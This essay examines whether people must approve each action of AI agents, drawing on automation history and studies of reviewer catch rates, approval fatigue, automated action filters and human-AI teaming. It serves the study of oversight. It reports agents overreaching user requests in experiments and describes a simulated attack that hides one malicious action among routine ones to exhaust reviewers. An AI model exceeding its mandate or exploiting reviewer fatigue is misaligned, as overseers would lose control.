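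Market pressure works much less well when someone other than the company bears the loss. A company whose AI wrongly rejects job applicants may never hear from them again. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries that cut corners on safety until regulation made companies bear the consequences, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and clothing factories. They also concede that both the market and regulators have handled social media badly, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their optimism about the market doesn't apply to the second kind, where an organisation could drop human approval without putting anything in its place.

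### Lifts, card payments and automated trading

Passenger lifts, card payments and share trading are a better test than electrification of whether a person must approve every decision, because a person used to act before each trip, payment or trade, and now usually doesn't. Electrification shows that a technology can take decades to spread, but electric motors didn't need a person to approve each operation.

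In a large office building of the early twentieth century, an attendant drove the passenger lift with a lever, judged by eye when it was level with the floor, and opened and closed the doors. This was similar in effect to approving a machine's proposals, because the lift didn't move until he had looked and decided that it could. Push-button lifts had existed since the 1890s, mainly in houses and small apartment buildings. Automatic levelling spread in the 1910s and 1920s, which left some attendants with little to do but press buttons and work the doors. In 1950 Otis installed lifts that needed no attendant in a Dallas office building. By about 1970, more than seventy years after the first push-button lifts, most attendants had gone.

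The lift attendant was replaced mostly by physical checks. An interlock keeps the lift from moving unless the doors are shut, and a governor triggers the brakes if it goes too fast. Passengers got an alarm and a telephone, and inspectors test the equipment regularly. Engineers had developed the most important of these devices well before building owners dismissed the attendants. The interlock also does part of the attendant's job better than he did, because it checks the doors on every trip and fatigue doesn't affect it.

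In the 1960s, a shop assistant who took a credit card would look for its number on a printed list of stolen cards. If the purchase was above a set amount, the shop phoned an authorisation centre, where a clerk looked up the account and approved or refused the purchase. Smaller purchases went through without a call, so approval was already selective. In 1973 the network that later became Visa began running a computer system that could authorise payments, and cheap terminals in the early 1980s let shops reach such systems without a phone conversation. People went on deciding the difficult cases for longer. In the late 1980s American Express built a program called the Authorizer's Assistant to advise the staff who decided on unusual purchases. By the early 1990s, banks were using neural networks to score payments for fraud. Software took about twenty years to take over most of the clerks' decisions,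 and people still investigate some suspicious payments.

Credit limits and fraud scores replaced the clerk's judgement, but a card payment is also easier to undo than a bank transfer, because the customer can dispute it and often get the money back. Since 1970, US law has also capped a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Banks and shops therefore bear most of the cost of fraud and have a strong reason to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor hope for this arrangement, in which regulation puts the loss on the businesses that can reduce it, and those businesses then find a control that is cheaper than a person.

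For most of the twentieth century, people had to agree to each share trade on an exchange. The Toronto Stock Exchange started matching some orders by computer in 1977, and by 2007 the New York Stock Exchange executed most of its trades automatically. Over the same thirty years, investment firms let software make more of the decisions about what to trade and when. Markets had some automatic safeguards, including market-wide halts introduced by exchanges after the 1987 crash, but these weren't enough.

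On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in the Flash Crash. According to a joint report published that September by the two main US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Others have disputed how much the program contributed to the crash.

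A trader with a veto over each order might have stopped the program, but only if he saw that each ordinary-looking sale was part of a collapse. The five-second pause didn't depend on anyone understanding the collapse. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, so part of the damage was reversible.

Within about five weeks, the SEC approved circuit breakers that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% in five minutes. In November 2010 it required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached the market, and in 2013 exchanges began to reject trades outside a moving price band. Even with the 2010 rules in place, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes in August 2012 and lost the company more than $460 million. The SEC later found that Knight's checks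 had been inadequate.

These cases are good evidence that approving each action isn't always necessary for safety, but much weaker evidence that organisations will have a substitute ready in time. Lift makers had working interlocks before the attendants left, whereas traders had gone without human approval for years before regulators discovered which safeguards were missing. All three cases are also more or less successes, and it is easy to find activities where people have kept the final say, such as flying airliners, which still carry pilots after decades of autopilots.

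In all three cases, a person still decided what the system was for. A passenger chooses the floor, a customer chooses what to buy, and a fund manager may choose how much to sell, though nobody else approves the individual steps any more. The finance director who sets the invoice agent's task and limits is in much the same position, except that he leaves more for the agent to work out.

### What automation leaves for people to do

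People who stay involved in an automated process may become worse at their part of it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories, power stations and aircraft. She wrote that designers often see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers don't know how to automate, which are usually the hardest. The operator also has to watch the system and take over if it fails.

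Bainbridge saw several problems with relying on a person to monitor an automated system and take over in emergencies. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. Skills fade when people don't use them, so an operator who takes over only in emergencies will be out of practice when one comes. And if the computer makes decisions faster than the operator can, using more information than she can hold in mind, she can't check in real time that they are correct. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

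This is a problem for approval of every decision. The clerk has to approve or reject each payment, so she is more active than someone watching an unchanging display. But if only one payment in 1,000 is wrong, she sees a bad one about every five weeks. As the agent improves, the bad ones get rarer and probably more subtle, and she has less reason to expect one. She may also forget how to match invoices if she no longer does it herself.

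Bainbridge's argument supports Narayanan and Kapoor's rejection of universal approval, but it also weakens the case for some of the alternatives. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring because it allows "human intervention when truly needed", but Bainbridge's paper is mostly about how poor people are at intervening in this way. A person who watches the invoice agent on a screen has all the clerk's problems and even less to do, since they don't have to press a button. Controls that don't need constant attention avoid this difficulty. The futures exchange's five-second pause, for example, worked without anyone watching for it. The argument therefore suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor should rely more on automatic stops and practised takeovers than on a person monitoring the system.

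### Whether an AI agent is anything like a lift

A critic could say that this history is irrelevant to AI agents. A lift can only go up, go down, stop and open its doors, so engineers can list nearly everything that might go wrong and build a device to guard against each failure. Card authorisation is harder, but each decision is still whether to accept or refuse one payment, and banks can learn from records of millions of past frauds. An AI agent with a browser and an email account can do far more things than anyone could list in advance.

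In *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (Prospect, 2025), Ethan Zuckerman is deeply sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor but worries that the word "normal" implies that AI behaves in ways people can understand. For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered most questions, even ones about the weather, by bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The likely cause was a change to the hidden instructions that its maker sends with each query. Rewording a sentence doesn't change how a lift behaves. When Zuckerman learned to program, the computer did exactly what he told it to, and the surprises came from his own mistakes. He thinks this is no longer true with large AI systems.

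Narayanan and Kapoor haven't discussed lifts, but their essay suggests they would say that an agent's reasoning may be open-ended while its effects are limited to narrow channels. However the invoice agent reasons, it can move money only through the bank's payment system, and the company can cap what that system will accept. The essay recommends giving an AI system only the access it needs and making its actions reversible where possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to require that a system work reliably on less critical tasks before they trust it with consequential ones. That requires good tests. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have co-written a paper that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. For example, a company would want to know whether an agent that gets 95%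 of invoices right fails on the same 5% each time or at random.

They could add that unpredictability is a problem for human approvers too. If nobody can list the ways an agent might go wrong, the clerk doesn't know what to look for either. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of an email attack in which a criminal has AI scan social media, choose a target and write a persuasive message. None of the steps is harmful by itself, and the harm comes from combining them. The essay uses this to show that a model can't tell whether it is helping a criminal. But a person who approves an agent's actions one at a time may have the same difficulty, since each approval prompt might look reasonable.

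This answer is convincing for the invoice agent but less so for an agent with broad access to a computer. Such an agent can act in many ways, and every restriction on its access also makes it less useful. Lifts became safe without attendants partly because they only needed to go up and down.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response published on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim about markets instead. It argues that the companies developing the most advanced AI are in a race, so they have a reason to accept models that make errors if those models let them move faster. Some may accept the errors because they believe the world will be safer if they reach superintelligence first. It adds that even a model that rarely makes errors could be dangerous, because one failure could be enough.

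The first of these points is about developers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss organisations that use AI, such as the manufacturer, which isn't racing anyone to superintelligence. The second point is harder to answer. Market penalties come only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a very large company could do terrible damage before it went out of business, and they say the solution is to prevent such concentrations of power. That may be right as policy, but it doesn't help an organisation that already runs something dangerous. The history of lifts and credit cards gives very little reason to remove human approval from decisions that could be catastrophic and irreversible.

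The law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work in Jotwell in June 2026, thinks the burden of proof should lie with people who say that AI will be unlike any earlier technology. That is reasonable in an argument about the future of humanity, but an organisation deciding whether to remove a person from a particular process should probably reverse the burden and require evidence that the process is safe without that person. Lift makers had to show that the doors wouldn't open between floors, and the safety record of earlier machines wouldn't have been enough.

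### How their predictions look in 2026

US firms in general have adopted AI fairly slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. At that rate, it would take between four and five more years to reach half of all firms. This fits what Narayanan and Kapoor expected, especially since a firm counts as a user even if it only drafts an occasional email with a chatbot. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel goes further and says that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

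Programming has been an exception to slow diffusion. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, calls adoption there "exceptionally rapid" and notes that the field has very few regulatory barriers. The essay is about jobs and argues that engineers are still needed, but such rapid adoption also means that organisations can't all rely on slow diffusion to give them time to work out their controls. Programmers were also among the first people to find permission prompts tiresome.

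Slow adoption doesn't show that AI is easy to control. For that, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a separate prediction that AI won't become much more capable than people assisted by AI. As two tests of this, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

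Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has held so far, though perhaps not for long. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites findings by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models have overtaken the median member of the public and are about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. If progress continued in a straight line, the models would draw level by the middle of 2027. The paper treats the prediction as already failing, which is premature, because drawing level with trained people isn't the same as meaningfully outperforming them. Still, the gap seems to be closing, and Narayanan and Kapoor said that human forecasters were already close to the limit of what anyone could predict. If AI went well past the best human teams, that would be hard to explain on their view.

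The evidence on persuasion looks worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Both groups surely count as trained humans. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in 2025 that tests of persuasion prove little when participants have little to lose. Their example was an experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, something people often do voluntarily. A donation isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the new result doesn't refute their prediction as worded, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. It does make the prediction less comforting, because the more reassuring half was that trained humans can keep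 up.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan said the normal technology framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to a footnote in the 2025 guide, the entire thesis might be wrong, and this is more likely if such self-improvement happens.

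AI's ability to persuade people who have little to lose may matter more to an organisation choosing between controls than Narayanan and Kapoor's caveat suggests. When the clerk approves a payment, she spends the company's money and saves herself some trouble, so an agent seeking her approval wouldn't have to persuade her to act against her own interests. If AI is already better than professionals at getting people to agree when they have little to lose, that is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it is a bigger problem for a safety rule that depends entirely on the clerk's willingness to refuse.

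## How much harm an approval step can prevent: the arithmetic

An approval step prevents harm only when the approver refuses a harmful action. How much harm it prevents therefore depends on how many harmful actions reach her and how often she recognises them.

Suppose an agent takes N actions a day, and a share p of them would do harm. A person reviews every action, spends time t on each, and stops a share d of the harmful ones, which is her catch rate. Then:

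- harmful actions that get through = N × p × (1 − d)
- review time = N × t

This calculation counts every harmful action equally. A clerk who stops one bad payment of €400,000 but misses nine of €40 has a catch rate of 10%, though she saves 99.9% of the money. A company that cares about the money can measure the catch rate in euros instead of payments.

The formulas also suggest that d stays the same when N changes, but there are several reasons to doubt this. If d did stay the same, reviewing more actions would never let more harm through, and the only objections to it would be the reviewer's time and the harmless actions she refused by mistake.

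### Why the catch rate may fall as actions are added

A reviewer with eight hours has nearly five minutes for each of 100 actions, but less than 30 seconds for each of 1,000. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) assume that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with review time, down to a minimum that further review can't reduce. The first minute of review is therefore more likely to catch an error than the fifth. They also treat review as a queue. If work arrives faster than the reviewer can clear it, the queue grows without limit, and waits get long well before that point. Other things being equal, work waits nearly five times as long when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time as when they are busy 80% of the time. Since every minute spent on one item delays all those waiting behind it, even a rational reviewer lets more items through unchecked when under pressure.

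This is theory, with no data from actual reviewers. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling radiologists' rate of examinations raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%, a real but limited loss.

Adding harmless actions also makes the harmful ones rarer, and people often miss rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed quadrupled when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people can still tell targets apart from other things about as well when targets are rare, but want more evidence before they report one. The effect was smaller in studies where people weren't told after each trial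 whether they were right, so it may also be smaller for a clerk who approves payments and seldom finds out that quickly. The experiments also involved searching pictures, so they are only a rough guide to reading invoices or commands.

The evidence on whether repetition alone makes people less responsive is mixed. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software showed them reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. But those who saw more patients were no less responsive, and responses to new reminders didn't decline over time. The number of prompts a person answers in a year may matter less than how many arrive together and how many are repeats.

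*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they left 22% fewer comments. A falling catch rate could explain these changes, but so could better code, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

### A worked example

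In this hypothetical example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. The company can have a person approve every action or use an automated filter that sends suspicious actions to a person and lets the rest run.

| | Approval of every action | Approval of filtered actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the reviewer sees | 1,000 | 60 |
| Harmful actions among them | 10 | 9 |
| Share of those she stops | 13.6% | 50% |
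| Harmful actions that get through | 8.64 | 5.5 |
| Time per action | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Review time per day | 8.3 hours | 5 hours |

The 13.6% is the paid testers' catch rate in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the other inputs are assumptions. With the filter, 5.5 harmful actions get through, of which the filter misses one and the reviewer wrongly approves 4.5. That is about three fewer than if the reviewer had to approve every action, and it takes less time. Reviewing every action would take more than an eight-hour day, so the backlog would grow by about 40 actions a day.

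The most important assumption is that the reviewer stops half of the harmful actions the filter sends her. She has ten times as long for each action, and 15% of what she sees is harmful instead of 1%, so she should do better than 13.6%. If she caught 13.6% of the remaining harmful actions in each half-minute, she would catch about 77% in five minutes. Some harmful actions will look fine however long she examines them, so 50% seems a reasonable estimate, but it isn't based on a measurement.

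To find the break-even, let f be the filter's catch rate, here the share of harmful actions it sends to the reviewer, and let s be the share of those that she stops. Together they stop f × s of the harmful actions. Selective approval therefore lets less harm through when:

f × s > d

In the example, 0.9 × 0.5 is 0.45, well above 0.136. With this filter, selective approval prevents more harm than reviewing every action as long as the reviewer stops more than about 15% (0.136 ÷ 0.9) of the harmful actions she sees.

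A filter that selects actions for human review stops no harm by itself, and it can keep some harmful actions from reaching the reviewer. If the reviewer were exactly as good with 1,000 actions as with 60, requiring approval for every action would always stop at least as many harmful ones. The harm-prevention case for selective approval therefore depends entirely on people reviewing better when they have fewer actions, more time and a higher share of real problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one comparison in which sending selected cases to people detected about 15% more covert misbehaviour than blanket oversight, at the same false-alarm rate. That is encouraging, but the gain might not hold at a different false-alarm rate.

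### When approval of every action wins

Changing the inputs can reverse the result.

| Situation | Catch rate when she reviews everything | Filter's catch rate | Share she must stop for selective approval to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 13.6% | 90% | More than 15% |
| Few actions, with time for each | 50% | 90% | More than 56% |
| A very attentive reviewer | 95% | 90% | Impossible |
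| A weak filter | 13.6% | 20% | More than 68% |
| A filter that misses almost everything | 13.6% | 10% | Impossible |

When there are only a few actions, a reviewer can take her time over all of them, and a filter mostly adds another way to miss something. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action. Another set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. (In a third group, an AI model did the reviewing.)

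People who had to approve every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach than people who set rules (about 60% compared with about 40%), but they answered 18 prompts instead of about 11. Yan's totals show that the rules worked adequately as a filter, since only about 6% of the overreaching actions ran automatically. However, people then approved more than half of the rest. Cutting 18 prompts to 11 evidently didn't make people more careful, though cutting 1,000 to 60 might.

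Assumptions about the reviewer can matter more than anything about the AI. *READY or Not* (2026) varied the assumed success rate of human review from 80% to 100%, kept the agents' results unchanged, and found that this assumption determined how much of the range of reliability targets could be reached. Even the lowest assumed rate, 80%, is nearly six times what Anthropic's testers achieved.

A company can also easily misjudge a filter it has barely tested. If the filter flags nine out of ten harmful actions in a trial, its true catch rate could plausibly be 60%. The reviewer in the worked example would then need to stop only 23% of what she saw, so the conclusion would still hold. But an attacker who learns what the filter looks for will try something else, and the catch rate for that could be close to zero.

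If a single error would be intolerable, the chance of at least one error matters, not the average number. A reviewer who catches 95% of harmful actions still has a 40% chance of missing at least one in ten, assuming that her mistakes are independent. The filter in the worked example misses one harmful action in ten, and even a careful reviewer can't catch those because she never sees them. If the company can say in advance which action would be intolerable, such as deleting its customer database, it can send every such action to a person or make it impossible for the agent. If it can't, reviewing everything could be the safer choice, but only if the reviewer is much more reliable than the filter and has few enough actions to review that she stays that way. Requiring approval for every action gives little protection against catastrophe if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful actions.

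### The cost of wrong refusals

A reviewer could achieve a perfect catch rate by refusing everything, so the catch rate alone can't show whether she is doing a good job. In the worked example there are 990 harmless actions a day. If she reviews all of them and wrongly refuses 2%, she blocks about 20. With the filter she sees only 51 harmless actions, so even if she becomes much more suspicious and refuses 10% of them, she blocks about five. A fuller comparison would add up three costs:

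total cost = harmful actions that get through × cost of each + harmless actions refused × cost of each + hours of review × hourly cost

The same trade-off arises when a filter blocks actions itself, without asking anyone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for a check with two stages. The fast first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. On the 1,000 actions in the example, the second stage would spare about 80 harmless actions a day and let through roughly one more harmful one. That is worth it unless a harmful action costs more than about 80 times as much as a wrong refusal. (The miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, so this is very rough.)

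Whether 80 is a high threshold depends on what happens after a refusal. A wrongly blocked programming agent usually finds another way to do the task, so the block causes one retry, and a destroyed database is surely worse than 80 retries. However, Claude Code stops and goes back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a stricter filter would bring back some of the interruptions that filtering was supposed to remove.

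### Attention as a budget

The catch rates so far have been fixed. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) makes the reviewer's reliability depend on how many prompts she has already received, because each one uses up some of her limited attention.

Turan put together 125 actions that a programming agent might take, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. A guard then let actions with low scores run and sent the others to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability follows this formula:

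r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. She is fully reliable up to her capacity, loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, and never falls below 20%. With a capacity of 25, she reaches that minimum at about the 65th review. If she has to review all 125 actions, she reviews nearly half of them at 20% reliability.

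In the simulation, the best share of actions for the guard to send to the reviewer was always below 100%. When her capacity was 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the guard sent her everything, but only 42% did if it sent her 64% of the actions. When her capacity was 50, the best share was 72%, which reduced the dangerous actions getting through from 39% to 22%.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many routine ones to wear the reviewer out. When the guard sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 routine ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent 26%, the attack began to succeed only at about 100 routine actions.

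The only human judgements in Turan's paper are Turan's own labels for the 125 actions. Turan simulated both the fatigue and the attack. The paper also finds only moderate agreement about which actions are risky, but the three "reviewers" were a language model playing different characters. Turan acknowledges this, and says that the main result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. Whether extra reviews do more harm than good depends on the rate at which Turan chose to make reviewers tire.

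The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which also used simulated human performance. Its reviewer improves during a short warm-up, then declines. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of total workload on real clinicians, which is some reason to doubt both curves.

Even at its best setting, Turan's guard sent the reviewer about two thirds of the actions. About two thirds of them were dangerous, and the risk scores didn't reliably identify which. So the simulation supports asking the reviewer about fewer than all actions, but not about only a few when the filter is poor.

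Turan excludes cases where the truth eventually comes out, as with bank fraud, because an organisation can then check both the person and the machine against it and use whichever does better. The manufacturer is mostly in this position. It could plant fake invoices among the real ones, with payment switched off for the fakes, and count how many the clerk stops when she reviews 200 invoices a week and when she reviews 20. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before any failure reveals it, so waiting for a real fraud would be a poor substitute for this test.

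## What controlled experiments show about human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a test on 1,053 people who were supervising Claude Code. The test was much like the one with planted invoices, and the 13.6% catch rate in the worked example comes from it.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment where Claude Code sent them permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated action check.

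The testers stopped 143 (13.6%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the check stopped 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in this table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
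| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone and 76 points more than the human alone.

The testers rarely caught dangerous commands that the software check missed, although people often want two checks for this purpose. They caught about 5% of those commands (6 of 116), compared with about 15% of the ones the check blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and a shortfall this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and software.

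The testers caught one extra dangerous command in about every 175. If 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, as in the worked example, a person would have to answer about 17,500 prompts to stop one dangerous action that the check would have allowed. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 146 hours. This might be worthwhile if the action would have destroyed the company's customer database, but most companies could find a better use for 146 hours of safety work.

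### How much of this is fatigue

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check performed equally well throughout. This looks like approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

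Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of the dangerous commands got through even early in a session. Giving reviewers shorter shifts would therefore not prevent most of them. The testers may not have understood the commands, may not have expected any of them to be dangerous, or may have been concentrating on the coding task. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

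### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad. The study also tested only one kind of task. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing real to lose. A programmer whose own project might disappear would presumably look harder, and would also know more about what a command could damage.

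Other features of the study probably made the testers perform better than people would in practice. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's harmful actions often look reasonable. It is hard to know which effects are larger. But even if programmers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would catch about 54%, still far below 89%.

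Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check in this study. This is a more serious omission, though the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. That may be good advice, but the study provides no evidence that people do better when the stakes are high.

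People can do much better than 13.6% under easier conditions. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the agent's overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and weren't writing software at the same time.

These participants distinguished between the bad actions, so they weren't just clicking "approve". About 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. About 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages. (The user hadn't asked for the phone call either, but someone might reasonably be glad of it, so approving it isn't clearly a mistake.)

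Reviewing fewer prompts did not appear to help Yan's third group catch more bad actions either. An AI model screened the 18 actions first, let eight harmless ones run, and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven bad ones. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 seconds for people who answered all 18. They blocked 54% of the bad actions, with no sign that the extra time helped. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so researchers still need to test a much larger cut in prompts with human reviewers.

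### People and AI together, compared with either alone

In many experiments on people and AI, a person sees a case and an AI's suggestion, then gives her own answer, with no agents or permission prompts involved. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems it covered. These experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to final approval, though an approver can often only accept or refuse, and the AI tested was mostly of an older kind.

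Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the joint result with the result of whichever did better alone. They expressed the difference as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. This lets researchers combine experiments that use different scoring scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

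On average, pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is stronger.

People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

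Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that one research team studied using the same experimental design. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI, while people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have trouble telling when the AI has misjudged it.

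This weakens the case for permanently requiring a person to approve every decision. If the AI gets better than the approver at a task, her veto may start to lower average accuracy. The veto could still be worth having if she catches serious errors and her own mistakes are minor, but someone would have to show that this is true.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an approver does (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the human-AI pairs seemed to gain slightly, but that could have been chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

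Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, with an almost completely different set of studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the pairs again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals in the two analyses overlap a lot, so the difference between their results isn't good evidence that pairs have got worse.

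AI agents did most of the work of finding the newer papers and extracting their results. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain errors. In both analyses, results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, which makes the average a poor prediction for any particular workplace. Even so, the two analyses covered different kinds of AI and found the same pattern.

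*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources. However, the trial didn't show that clinicians using AI did better than the AI alone.

The newer analysis also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI divided the work. This is only a correlation across experiments. If dividing the work does cause the improvement, the manufacturer should perhaps have its clerk phone suppliers about new bank details, which the agent can't easily do, instead of matching invoices to orders a second time.

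### What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

For safety, the most important cases are those where the AI is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and gave a final answer.

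With the AI's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the AI's own answer was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, a figure calculated from the study's other results.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians caught 31 of the AI's 92 mistakes, about 34%. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where the AI was right. If they had accepted all of the AI's answers on these questions without review, they would have been right in 36 more cases.

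This result might not carry over to a clinic. The questions came from public test sets, which may have been in the AI's training data. On open-ended questions about recently published cases, a version of the same system was right only about 62% of the time, though the two kinds of question aren't directly comparable. Where the AI is that unreliable, a physician's judgement probably adds much more.

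Automation bias appeared mainly when the AI's mistakes came with sources that seemed to support them. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The difference is very large, though the numbers are small.

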